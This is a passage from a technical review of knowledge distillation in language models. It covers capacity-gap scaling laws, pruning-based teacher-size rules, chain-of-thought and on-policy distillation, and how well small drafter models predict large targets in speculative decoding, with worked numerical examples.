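The factor in square brackets depends on how the teacher's loss, L_T, compares with L̃_S, the loss the same student would have reached by training on the same amount of real text without a teacher. When L_T is far above d₁L̃_S, the teacher is much weaker than the student, the factor is close to 0, and the student's loss nearly equals the teacher's. When L_T is far below d₁L̃_S, the factor is close to 1 and no longer reduces the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. The constant d₁ sets where the factor shifts between 0 and 1, and f₁ sets how gradual the shift is.

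Such a curve is called a broken power law because it follows a different power of L_T on each side of the switch. The shortfall is proportional to L_T^(−c₀−c₁) for weak teachers and to L_T^(−c₀) for strong ones.

A calculation with illustrative round numbers, not the fitted constants, shows how this produces a capacity gap. Let c₀ = 2, c₁ = 300, f₁ = 0.1 and d₁ = 1.25, and suppose the student's own factor is 2.4 and it reaches a loss of 2.40 without a teacher. The switch then occurs at a teacher loss of 1.25 × 2.40 = 3.0.

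| Teacher | Teacher's loss L_T | 2.4 × L_T^(−2) | Switch factor | Shortfall | Student's loss L_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2.60 |
| Well matched | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.33 |
| Too strong | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 2.42 |

Trained alone, the student would reach a loss of 2.40. With the weak teacher it does worse, because it matches that teacher's higher loss almost exactly. With the well-matched teacher it does better than it would alone. The strongest teacher is 0.40 nats better than the well-matched one, but the student's shortfall grows by 0.49, so the student ends up at 2.42, slightly worse than with no teacher. In general, a stronger teacher makes the student worse whenever the shortfall grows by more than the teacher improves.

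Busbridge and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to 697 training runs. The formula matches the losses to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used for the fit. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve over the range they covered, but not independent evidence that a capacity gap exists, because they chose an equation that would have one. They also chose it so that an infinitely capable student matches any teacher and a useless teacher produces a useless student.

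The formula also cannot predict a student that beats its teacher, because the shortfall is positive for all positive constants. In the experiments, a student larger than its teacher did beat it when trained for a limited time. With much more text from the same teacher, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

The shortfall is also distinct from the KL divergence, which averages the difference in surprise over the teacher's predicted distribution rather than over real text. The two are equal if the teacher's probabilities are exactly right, but can differ considerably otherwise. In the example at the start of this section, the weak teacher gives A a probability of 0.60. A student that gives A 0.70 has a KL divergence of 0.023 nats from this teacher, but its shortfall is negative because 0.70 is closer to the true 0.90.

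### A case where the cause is known

None of this explains why the shortfall grows so fast. Busbridge and colleagues therefore built a mathematical example, a form of kernel regression, in which the student has unlimited data and always finds its best solution, so estimation and optimization error are both zero.

In this example, every function is a mixture of basic patterns, completely described by the amount of each pattern. The squared distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their amounts. The teacher can use only the first m patterns and the student only the first n. Each also has a limit on the sum of its squared amounts.

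1. The target contains each of the four patterns in the amount 1. The sum of the squares is 4.
2. The teacher gets as close to the target as it can with its m patterns and a budget of 2. If it has one or two patterns, it can afford the full amount of each. If it has more, it has to reduce them all.
3. The student has two patterns and the same budget. It gets as close as it can to the *teacher*, which means copying the teacher's amounts for those two patterns and leaving out the rest.
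4. Finally, both are compared with the target.

| Teacher's patterns | Teacher's amounts | Teacher's error | Student's amounts | Copying error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 1, 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82, 0 | 1.10 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.67 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.17 |

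The teacher improves from row to row. The student improves until the teacher has as many patterns as it has, and then gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues prove that the same happens for any target of this kind, provided that the target exceeds the teacher's budget and the student's budget is no larger than the teacher's. If the student's budget is the smaller of the two, its error can stay level for a while before it rises. (The written proof swaps the conditions for the level and the rising part, but its formulas give this order.)

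Here the copying error is pure approximation error, because the student's class doesn't contain the third and fourth patterns. The student's error against the target rises for a different reason, which is that the larger teacher has reduced the two patterns they share to make room for patterns the student can't use. This keeps the student's error above 2.00, the lowest that a student with two patterns can reach, whichever teacher it has.

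Without the teacher's budget, the capacity gap disappears. A teacher with four patterns would match the target exactly, with the amounts 1, 1, 1 and 1. The student would copy the first two and reach its best possible error of 2.00. Its copying error would also be 2.00, the largest of all, so a student can be further than ever from its teacher without doing any worse on the task. The student does worse only if the teacher is worse at something the student could have learned from it.

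It is unclear whether large language models make this kind of sacrifice. In the example, the teacher's budget stays the same however many patterns it can use, while a larger network usually has more capacity for everything. Busbridge and colleagues believe the principle carries over to neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

They tested it on small networks with an artificial puzzle. The input is a row of digits from 0 to 2 and a pointer to one position. If the digit there is 0, the answer is that position. Otherwise, the network has to find the other position that holds the same digit. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the puzzle combined these two rules, one easy and one hard.

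The networks had two hidden layers and differed only in width. A student 256 units wide improved as its teacher got wider, up to a point, and then got worse. Very small students learned little from any teacher, and large ones matched their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues then kept the teacher's width at 512 units and varied only how much it trained. The student again did best with a teacher that had learned the puzzle incompletely. This experiment separates the effect of what a teacher has learned from the effect of its size more cleanly than the large experiments do. But these students learned by ordinary training, so optimization error may have contributed.

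### Is there a best ratio of sizes?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier suggested a much simpler rule in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*. They distilled GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the best teacher for each size of student had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. A straight line fitted their points almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9957, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

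They then distilled three versions of the language model LLaMA2 into students with 3 billion parameters, for which the rule recommends a teacher with about 7.5 billion.

| Student's score | 7B teacher | 13B teacher | 70B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 22.5 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.0 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
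| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 28.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |

The smallest teacher gave the best student in each of these tests. The MMLU scores are weak evidence, since guessing among four answers gives 25%, but the differences on the other tests are considerable.

The study's design allows another explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning its teacher, which means deleting the parts that contributed least, and then trained it to recover. To reach 3 billion parameters, they had to delete a little over half of the 7-billion model but about 96% of the 70-billion one. The students of larger teachers therefore started out more badly damaged. A ratio of 2.5 corresponds to deleting 60% of the weights, so the rule may be as much about how far a network can be pruned as about how strong a teacher a student can learn from.

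The almost perfect line is also less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues set each student's size by deleting a fixed share of its teacher's weights. If the same share gives the best result for every teacher, the ratio of student to teacher size is constant, and the points must fall on a line.

Correct labels also made up half of the loss in this study, so it concerns the student's performance on data rather than its fidelity to the teacher. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a 5-billion-parameter teacher assistant between the 7-billion-parameter teacher and the 3-billion-parameter student, all six test scores fell. This is weak evidence against assistants, which are meant for much larger gaps, and Zhang and colleagues concede that one might still help with the 70-billion-parameter teacher.

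One of their own results suggests that the teacher's size isn't decisive. LLaMA3.1-8B is only slightly larger than LLaMA2-7B, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion and is a much better model. Its 3-billion-parameter student did better than LLaMA2-7B's on every test, for example scoring 10.4 against 8.1 in school mathematics. Part of the advantage may come from the better weights the student inherited. Still, a rule based only on parameter counts would barely distinguish the two teachers.

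Busbridge and colleagues accept the linear rule as a special case of their law. The rule holds only when every teacher trains with the most efficient balance of size and data, because a teacher's size then determines its loss, and a rule about the best teacher loss can be restated as one about the best teacher size. In their law, the best teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size, and for a given student it also falls slightly as the student trains on more text. The best teacher for a student can therefore change during training, which a fixed ratio of sizes doesn't allow.

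### How much of the gap is approximation error?

With unlimited training data, the ordinary scaling law leaves a loss of

L(N) = E + (A/N^α)^γ

The second part depends only on the model's size. Busbridge and colleagues interpret L(N) as the lowest loss that the model's hypothesis class allows, which would make the second part the class's approximation error. They reason that distillation changes how a student searches this class but not what the class contains, so a distilled student's loss shouldn't be able to go below L(N). Their distillation law is consistent with this, as it predicts a loss of about L(N) for students with 100 million to 100 billion parameters, given unlimited text and the best possible teacher.

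A good teacher lets a student learn faster but doesn't raise the limit of what it can learn. Distillation did better than ordinary training with modest amounts of text or computation, but ordinary training caught up with enough of either. When the computation used to train the teacher was also counted, the best distilled student never beat one trained directly on text with the same total computation.

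L(N) is still only an upper estimate of approximation error. It comes from extending a curve from ordinary training runs to infinite data. If training regularly misses the best weights, and by more in small networks than in large ones, the term that depends on N includes that optimization error. Experiments with students as large as their teachers show that training can miss the best weights by a wide margin.

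The shortfall in the distillation law is even harder to interpret. It depends on the student's size and the teacher's loss, but not on the teacher's size. When the two models are equally large, the approximation error is zero, but the formula still gives a positive shortfall, even with unlimited text. So at least when the sizes match, some of the shortfall must come from something other than approximation error, or from an inaccuracy in the fit.

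The law can also hold only up to a point. If a perfect teacher's probabilities exactly matched those of real text, the average distillation loss over real contexts would equal the student's expected loss against data. Distillation would then be ordinary training with less noise, because the student would see the true probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the token that occurred. With unlimited text, the two methods would have the same best solution.

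The fitted law instead predicts that the shortfall keeps growing as L_T falls towards E, and that with unlimited text every teacher better than the optimal one produces a student worse than L(N). A perfect teacher's student would then do worse than L(N) even though its task is identical to ordinary training. So if the law is right about the teachers that Busbridge and colleagues tested, the curve must bend back down somewhere between the best of them and a perfect one. None of those teachers was close enough to perfect to show where.

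The extra loss on real text depends on the teacher's remaining errors and how they interact with what the student can learn. A student that only has to predict real text can avoid this loss by using a weaker teacher or training on the text directly, but these options don't help a learner that has to predict the stronger model itself. That learner's error is measured by its KL divergence from the teacher, which rose with every improvement of the teacher in these experiments. Even with a perfect teacher, the divergence would stay above zero if the student's model class didn't contain the true probabilities.

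## Learning from a stronger model's written answers

Companies that sell access to a language model often return only the text it writes. A student model trained on this text gets one sampled token at each position, not the probabilities the teacher assigned to the possible tokens. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that even when the probabilities are available, they may be unusable because models from different families often divide text into different tokens.

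If the teacher samples at temperature 1, training on its text gives the student the same average loss as training on its probabilities, so with unlimited text the best student is the same. With limited text, the estimation error is larger than it would be with the probabilities. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some context, ten samples will miss the least likely token 35% of the time, and in long texts most contexts occur only once.

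The text is also often a biased sample of the teacher's output. Developers commonly have the teacher write its most likely token at every step, which turns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 1, 0 and 0, and they discard solutions with wrong answers. A student that fits such text perfectly still doesn't match the teacher's probabilities.

### Style and ability

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters judged about 70% of their best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column below compares ChatGPT's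 answer with a second one of its own, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation models' knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score to 27%. The test accepts only exact matches, so both changes may partly reflect the format of the answers. Still, a 13-billion-parameter model could evidently score much closer to ChatGPT than it did after broad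 imitation. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the base model's weaker knowledge. They argued that the imitation data, about a thousandth of what the model had seen in its original training, was too little to make up for it.

Later work has shown that text alone can transfer real ability, at least on narrow tasks where the teacher writes out its reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues, for example, tested models on puzzles about who ends up with which of seven objects after a series of swaps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 16% of these puzzles when it saw only a few examples, and 97% after training on 146 solutions by a 72-billion-parameter model.

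### Do small students need weaker teachers?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a capacity gap in this kind of training. They fine-tuned ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on written solutions to mathematics problems from a set of 7,500. One comparison used two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one that wrote long solutions with much checking and backtracking and one that wrote short solutions. The other used a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. In each comparison, the two teachers' students trained on the same problems, which both teachers had solved correctly. The scores here are averages over five mathematics tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

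| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and the two smallest did better with the small teacher. Students from the Llama family showed a similar pattern. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the average by 0.7 points, nearly the whole difference between the two teachers for the 1.5B student. The 7-point advantage of short reasoning for the same student is less likely to be due to chance.

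A 1.5B student that already specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long reasoning than the general model of the same size, and gained more from the large teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. The length of the reasoning can also be a problem in itself. A small student trained on long reasoning wrote answers averaging 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 after training on short reasoning, and in one example it repeated itself without stopping.

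Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated these experiments with the published data and added a missing baseline, each student's score before distillation. Most students scored lower after distillation than before it, so the original experiment had mostly compared how much different teachers lowered their students' scores. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't know the cause, but students trained for fewer update steps lost less. This effect of step count also undermines a remedy proposed by Li, Yue and colleagues, which was to mix one part long or large-teacher solutions with four parts easier ones. Their mixed training used a tenth as many update steps as the training they compared it with. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7B student for equally few steps on the large teacher's solutions alone, it did at least as well as with the mixture.

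### A test where distillation helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed a comparison closer to practical use. They took 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Every student was smaller than its teachers. The training set for each teacher included every training problem it solved correctly, not just those that both teachers solved. One pair of teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters. The other pair was the same two 32-billion-parameter models as before, one with short and one with long reasoning.

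They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and its advantage shrank or reversed at larger student sizes. When they compared small and large teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed a capacity gap. When they compared short and long reasoning, distillation reliably helped on 10 tasks, only 2 of which showed a gap.

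Eight out of 11 tasks is too many to call a rare exception, but the count is uncertain. Most results come from a single training run, and most tasks have only 100 test questions, so chance alone can easily produce a difference of several points. The 14B teacher gave the better 0.5B student in all eight tasks, by between 2 and 8 points in five of them and by 15, 16 and 26 points in the other three. If the two teachers were equally good, the smaller one would still give the better student in at least 8 of 11 tasks about 11% of the time. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise is more likely to hide a capacity gap than to create one. That is doubtful, because a lead due to chance at 0.5B will usually shrink as larger students of both teachers approach a perfect score.

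They repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap, but none of those four tasks was among the eight. The average accuracy over all 15 tasks is more informative, since together they have almost 1,500 test questions.

| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 48.7% |
| 1.5B | 67.2% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
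| 3B | 74.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| 7B | 78.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

Only the smallest student did better with the smaller teacher, and long reasoning was slightly better at every student size. The larger teacher helped the other students more largely because it supplied more correct solutions. On a task about closing brackets, the 14B teacher solved 49 of the training problems and its 1.5B student scored 14%, while the 72B teacher solved 90 and its 1.5B student scored 49%. When the two students trained only on the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, both scored 12%. The 0.5B student scored about 4 points higher on average with the smaller teacher, whether it trained on all the solved problems or only the shared ones, so that difference did not depend on the amount of data.

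So there is some evidence of a capacity gap for very small students, but not for long reasoning in general. Li, Yue and colleagues' results for long reasoning may result more from fine-tuning models on mathematics they could already do. Neither study can separate a small student's approximation error from its optimization error, because both compare only the scores that students reached after ordinary training.

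### Two ways to be a bad copy

When a student can't match its teacher, the loss function determines where it makes errors. Training on fairly sampled teacher text minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), which weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability p. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), weights discrepancies by the student's probability q.

Suppose a teacher model has to name the weekday of a meeting and gives high probability to two answers, Monday and Friday. The student model's distribution can have only one peak, either wide enough to cover the whole week or narrow enough to cover a single day.

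| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.485 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.485 | – | – |
| Wide student | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the wide student because it heavily penalises the narrow one for giving Friday a probability of only 0.01 when the teacher gives it almost 0.5. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student because the wide one puts 60% of its probability on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which are very unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show the same effect with a two-peaked teacher and a student restricted to a single bell curve. If the student could reproduce the teacher exactly, both divergences would be zero and the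 choice between them would not affect the best solution.

The narrow student is better for answering questions itself, because it nearly always gives an answer that the teacher might have given, but the wide student is safer for predicting what the teacher will say. When the teacher answers "Friday", the wide student's surprisal is 1.6 nats and the narrow student's is 4.6. A method that improves a student's answers by lowering reverse KL can therefore make it worse at predicting its teacher.

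### Letting the student write

Training on the teacher's text has another weakness, which grows with the length of the answer. The student learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but when it writes an answer itself, it has to continue its own. After it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that no training example covered.

Suppose a student model has a 0.001 probability of going wrong at each token and never recovers. On average, about 5 tokens are affected in a 100-token answer and about 368 in a 1,000-token answer, which is 75 times as many in a text ten times as long. If the student recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Song and Zheng connect this accumulation of errors to DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2011. The DAgger analysis shows that a small error rate on the expert's own path can lead to a total loss that grows with the square of the path's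 length. Asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached reduces this growth, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn how.

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models.

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose.
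3. Each token gets the score ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for it and q the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

On average, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising it lowers that divergence. Some versions compare the full probabilities at each position, and some use forward KL on the student's text, since the text and the divergence can be chosen separately. All of them need the teacher's probabilities, so someone who can see only its written answers can't use them.

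Scoring only the tokens that the student writes also gives it little information about good tokens that it rarely writes. In the example above, the narrow student says Friday once in a hundred answers. Friday scores +3.9 in that answer, but nothing in the other answers points the student to it. Song and Zheng note that such training can suppress a bad token without showing which token should replace it.

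### Does on-policy distillation narrow the gap?

Li, Zuo and colleagues report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation and found substantial gains. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reproduced Qwen3's procedure with a fraction of the computation needed for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. These results show that on-policy distillation is useful, but they don't show that it removes the capacity gap.

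In one of their own experiments, Li, Zuo and colleagues tested two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first was a copy of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, with slightly higher scores than the first teacher. The student closed over 80% of the score gap when it learned from the 1.5B teacher, but did not improve at all with the 7B one.

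The student's success with the 1.5B teacher isn't evidence about differences in size, because the two have the same design. But that teacher scored almost as well as the 7B one, so a network of the student's size can reach that level. The student's failure to improve with the 7B teacher therefore wasn't caused by a limit on what such a network can achieve. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the 7B teacher's corrections partly cancelled out across the tokens of an answer, though they haven't tested this directly.

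In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two students with five teachers each and measured the average gain on six mathematics competitions.

| Teacher of the 1.5B student | Gain | Teacher of the 1.7B student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | +11.0 | Qwen3-4B, further trained on mathematics | +15.3 |
| JustRL-1.5B | +8.1 | Qwen3-4B, further trained on code | +8.8 |
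| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.5 | Qwen3-8B, further trained on mathematics | +5.1 |
| Light-R1-7B | +0.7 | Qwen3-8B | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +0.2 | Qwen3-4B | +0.5 |

The teacher's own test performance was almost uncorrelated with the gain across the ten pairs. In the distillation scaling law, by contrast, the teacher's loss was enough to predict a given student's performance. Larger teachers in the ten pairs tended to give smaller gains, but the trend is uncertain because the sample is small and the teachers' size and training varied together. Plain Qwen3-8B was a slightly better teacher than plain Qwen3-4B, and further training of the teacher made a much bigger difference than its size.

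Yang and colleagues found that students trained only on problems that both of their candidate teachers had got wrong gained as much as those trained only on problems both had got right, so the students were not simply copying correct answers. The researchers think the student learns, among other things, when to remain uncertain and keep several lines of reasoning open. To test this, they built an artificial teacher for the 1.5B student that ranked possible tokens exactly as the student did but was as uncertain at each position as JustRL-1.5B. This teacher raised the student's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the real JustRL-1.5B after the same amount of training.

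The capacity gap can also appear in on-policy training. *SOD* (2026), a study of small models that use tools, found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B one. When different steps of the student's work were given different weights, the student did better with the 14B teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that limiting extreme scores from the teacher reduces the gap. At least part of the gap was therefore not approximation error, as with the image classifiers whose teachers had adjusted temperatures.

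The method is also less reliable for long answers, where it should help most. Li, Zuo and colleagues had the JustRL teacher take over answers that the student had begun. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's own. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. The teacher had trouble recovering from the student's mistakes, and the argument from DAgger depends on its ability to do so. In training, limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per answer worked best, and at 10,000 or more the student became unstable.

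When on-policy distillation works, the student and teacher become more alike in which tokens they rank as most likely. In Li, Zuo and colleagues' successful runs, the overlap between the two models' top 16 tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%. But they measured this on text the student had written, which makes it a lenient test of whether the student can predict what the teacher will write.

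## Predicting a larger model without becoming it

Distillation trains a student to do what its teacher does. A forecaster has to predict what another model will do, and may never need to do it itself. For example, a person can predict that a calculator will multiply two long numbers correctly without knowing the product. But forecasting is stricter in one way, because a forecaster that predicts the wrong method has made an error, even if a student could use that method to solve the problem.

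The difficulty depends on whether the forecaster has to predict the exact words of a model's answer or only the choice the answer expresses, such as which option the model picks or whether it would change its answer if questioned.

### Guessing the next words

The largest body of evidence about small models predicting the words of large ones comes from speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described in 2023. A small model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens of a large one, the target, which then checks them all in a single run. This saves time because a language model normally needs a separate run for every token it writes.

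1. The drafter writes a few tokens, sampling each from its own probabilities q.
2. The target computes its own probabilities p at all of these positions in one run.
3. Going from left to right, the procedure accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the probabilities by which the target exceeds the drafter, max(0, p − q), rescaled to sum to 1. If it accepts the whole draft, the target adds one more token.

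Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, show how the chance of acceptance follows from these rules. The drafter proposes x with probability q(x), and the procedure then accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The chance that both happen is the product of the two, which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives

chance of acceptance = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

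This sum is the overlap of the two distributions. In the three-token example, where the teacher's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The procedure can reject only B, because B is the only token the student proposes too often. The student proposes B 30% of the time, and the procedure accepts two thirds of those proposals. It replaces the other third, which is 10% of all proposals, with A, the only token to which the teacher gives more probability than the student does. The final probabilities are therefore 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the teacher's. A poor drafter makes the method slower but doesn't change the distribution of its output.

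The acceptance rate measures how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's, while ordinary accuracy also depends on how random the teacher's choices are. An acceptance rate of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the student correctly predicts 90% of the teacher's words. Even an exact copy of the teacher, with an overlap of 1, would often be wrong about the next word. If the copy and the teacher each drew a token independently, they would agree only 54% of the time. The copy would do best by always guessing A, which would be right 70% of the time. It would be wrong the other 30% because the teacher picks its words at random, and no predictor can remove that randomness.

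Small errors accumulate quickly over a text. If each token has a 90% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, a run of 10 tokens is accepted in full 35% of the time, and a run of 100 about once in 38,000 attempts. The drafter does not need such long runs, because after every rejection it restarts from the target's own token. It only has to predict the next few tokens of a text that the target has written so far.

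This is enough to save a lot of time. If the drafter writes γ tokens per cycle and each has the same independent chance α of acceptance, a cycle yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average, including the one the target supplies. With four drafted tokens, that is 4.1 tokens at α = 0.9 and 2.3 at α = 0.6. If each run of the drafter takes 1% as long as a run of the target, the system is 3.9 times as fast as the target alone at α = 0.9 and 2.2 times as fast at α = 0.6.

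### How acceptance depends on size

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) reports estimated acceptance rates for 13 targets and 10 drafters on HellaSwag, a test in which models continue descriptions of everyday scenes. The models include Meta's older OPT family and Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Target | OPT-125M as drafter | OPT-2.7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
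|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| OPT-66B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Within each family, larger drafters predicted every target better, but the gains were modest. OPT-2.7B has more than 20 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but its acceptance rates were only 0.07 to 0.08 higher. Training also matters. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model trained on about a hundred times as much text, matched or beat the much larger OPT-2.7B on the three targets outside the OPT family.

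The size of the target had no consistent effect. The OPT drafters guessed the 66-billion-parameter OPT model better than the 13-billion one, whereas the larger of the two Qwen1.5 targets was harder for every drafter. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog also fitted a formula to all the pairs, using each model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token and is lower for better models:

α = 0.642 − 0.0067 × (drafter's perplexity) + 0.0130 × (target's perplexity)

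By this formula, a better drafter raises acceptance and a better target lowers it slightly. The formula explains about 60% of the variation, and the target's effect is indistinguishable from noise when the drafter is held fixed. In Busbridge and colleagues' distillation experiments, by contrast, every improvement in the teacher moved it further from its student. But those students had trained on their teachers' probabilities, whereas the drafters here had never trained on their targets. The models in the distillation experiments also all belonged to one family, whereas the targets here differed in design, tokens and training data. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog also infer α from a quantity that they define in more than one way, so their rates are more reliable for comparing drafter-target pairs than as exact probabilities.

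Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding*, varied the drafter's capacity more systematically. They built drafters with different numbers of layers and counted the tokens that the target accepted per cycle. The average fits a logarithm:

accepted tokens per cycle ≈ 4.61 + 0.74 × log₁₀(number of layers)

A drafter with one layer had an average of 4.6 tokens accepted, and one with ten layers had 5.35. Each doubling of the layers added about 0.22 tokens, so each further accepted token required far more capacity than the one before. Extra training text had an even smaller effect, as increasing it from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the average from 5.13 to 5.43.

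These drafters predict nearly five tokens in a row correctly with a single layer, but they have help that an outside forecaster would lack. They receive the target's hidden states, which are the internal numbers it has computed for the text so far, and use the target's final layer to turn their results into tokens. They also propose a tree of possible continuations, and the count of nearly five is the length of the longest branch that the target accepts.

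The training goal also matters when the drafter is too small to match the target. Xia and colleagues point out that minimizing the KL divergence, the usual goal, and maximizing the overlap have the same best solution only if the drafter can reproduce the target exactly. In the earlier weekday example, the student that spread its probability over the whole week had the lower KL divergence from the teacher, but its overlap with the teacher was only 0.43, compared with 0.525 for the student that concentrated on Monday. The student that concentrated on Monday would therefore be the better drafter. Xia and colleagues report longer runs of accepted tokens when they train drafters directly for acceptance.

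### Is the best drafter 200 times smaller?

Since a larger drafter guesses better but takes longer, some size in between gives the highest speed. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog looked for it by combining the speed-up formula with their formula for acceptance and a scaling law that predicts perplexity from size and training data. Their result for the best drafter is

drafter's parameters = 0.00271 × (target's parameters) + 87.1 million

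They summarise this as a drafter about 200 times smaller than the target, and say the ratio approaches this value for large targets. But their formula gives a limit of 1/0.00271, or about 369, because the fixed 87.1 million matters less as the target grows.

| Target | Best drafter by the formula | Target is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 122 million | 106 |
| 38 billion | 190 million | 200 |
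| 70 billion | 277 million | 253 |
| 110 billion | 385 million | 286 |
| No limit | – | 369 |

A factor of 200 is a fair average over the paper's targets, which had 13 to 110 billion parameters, but it is exact only near 38 billion. The figure may come from another fit in the same paper, where the matching coefficient is 0.00489 and its inverse is 204. But that fit also has terms for the amount of training data, which lower the ratio of drafter size to target size, so the coefficient alone doesn't give that ratio.

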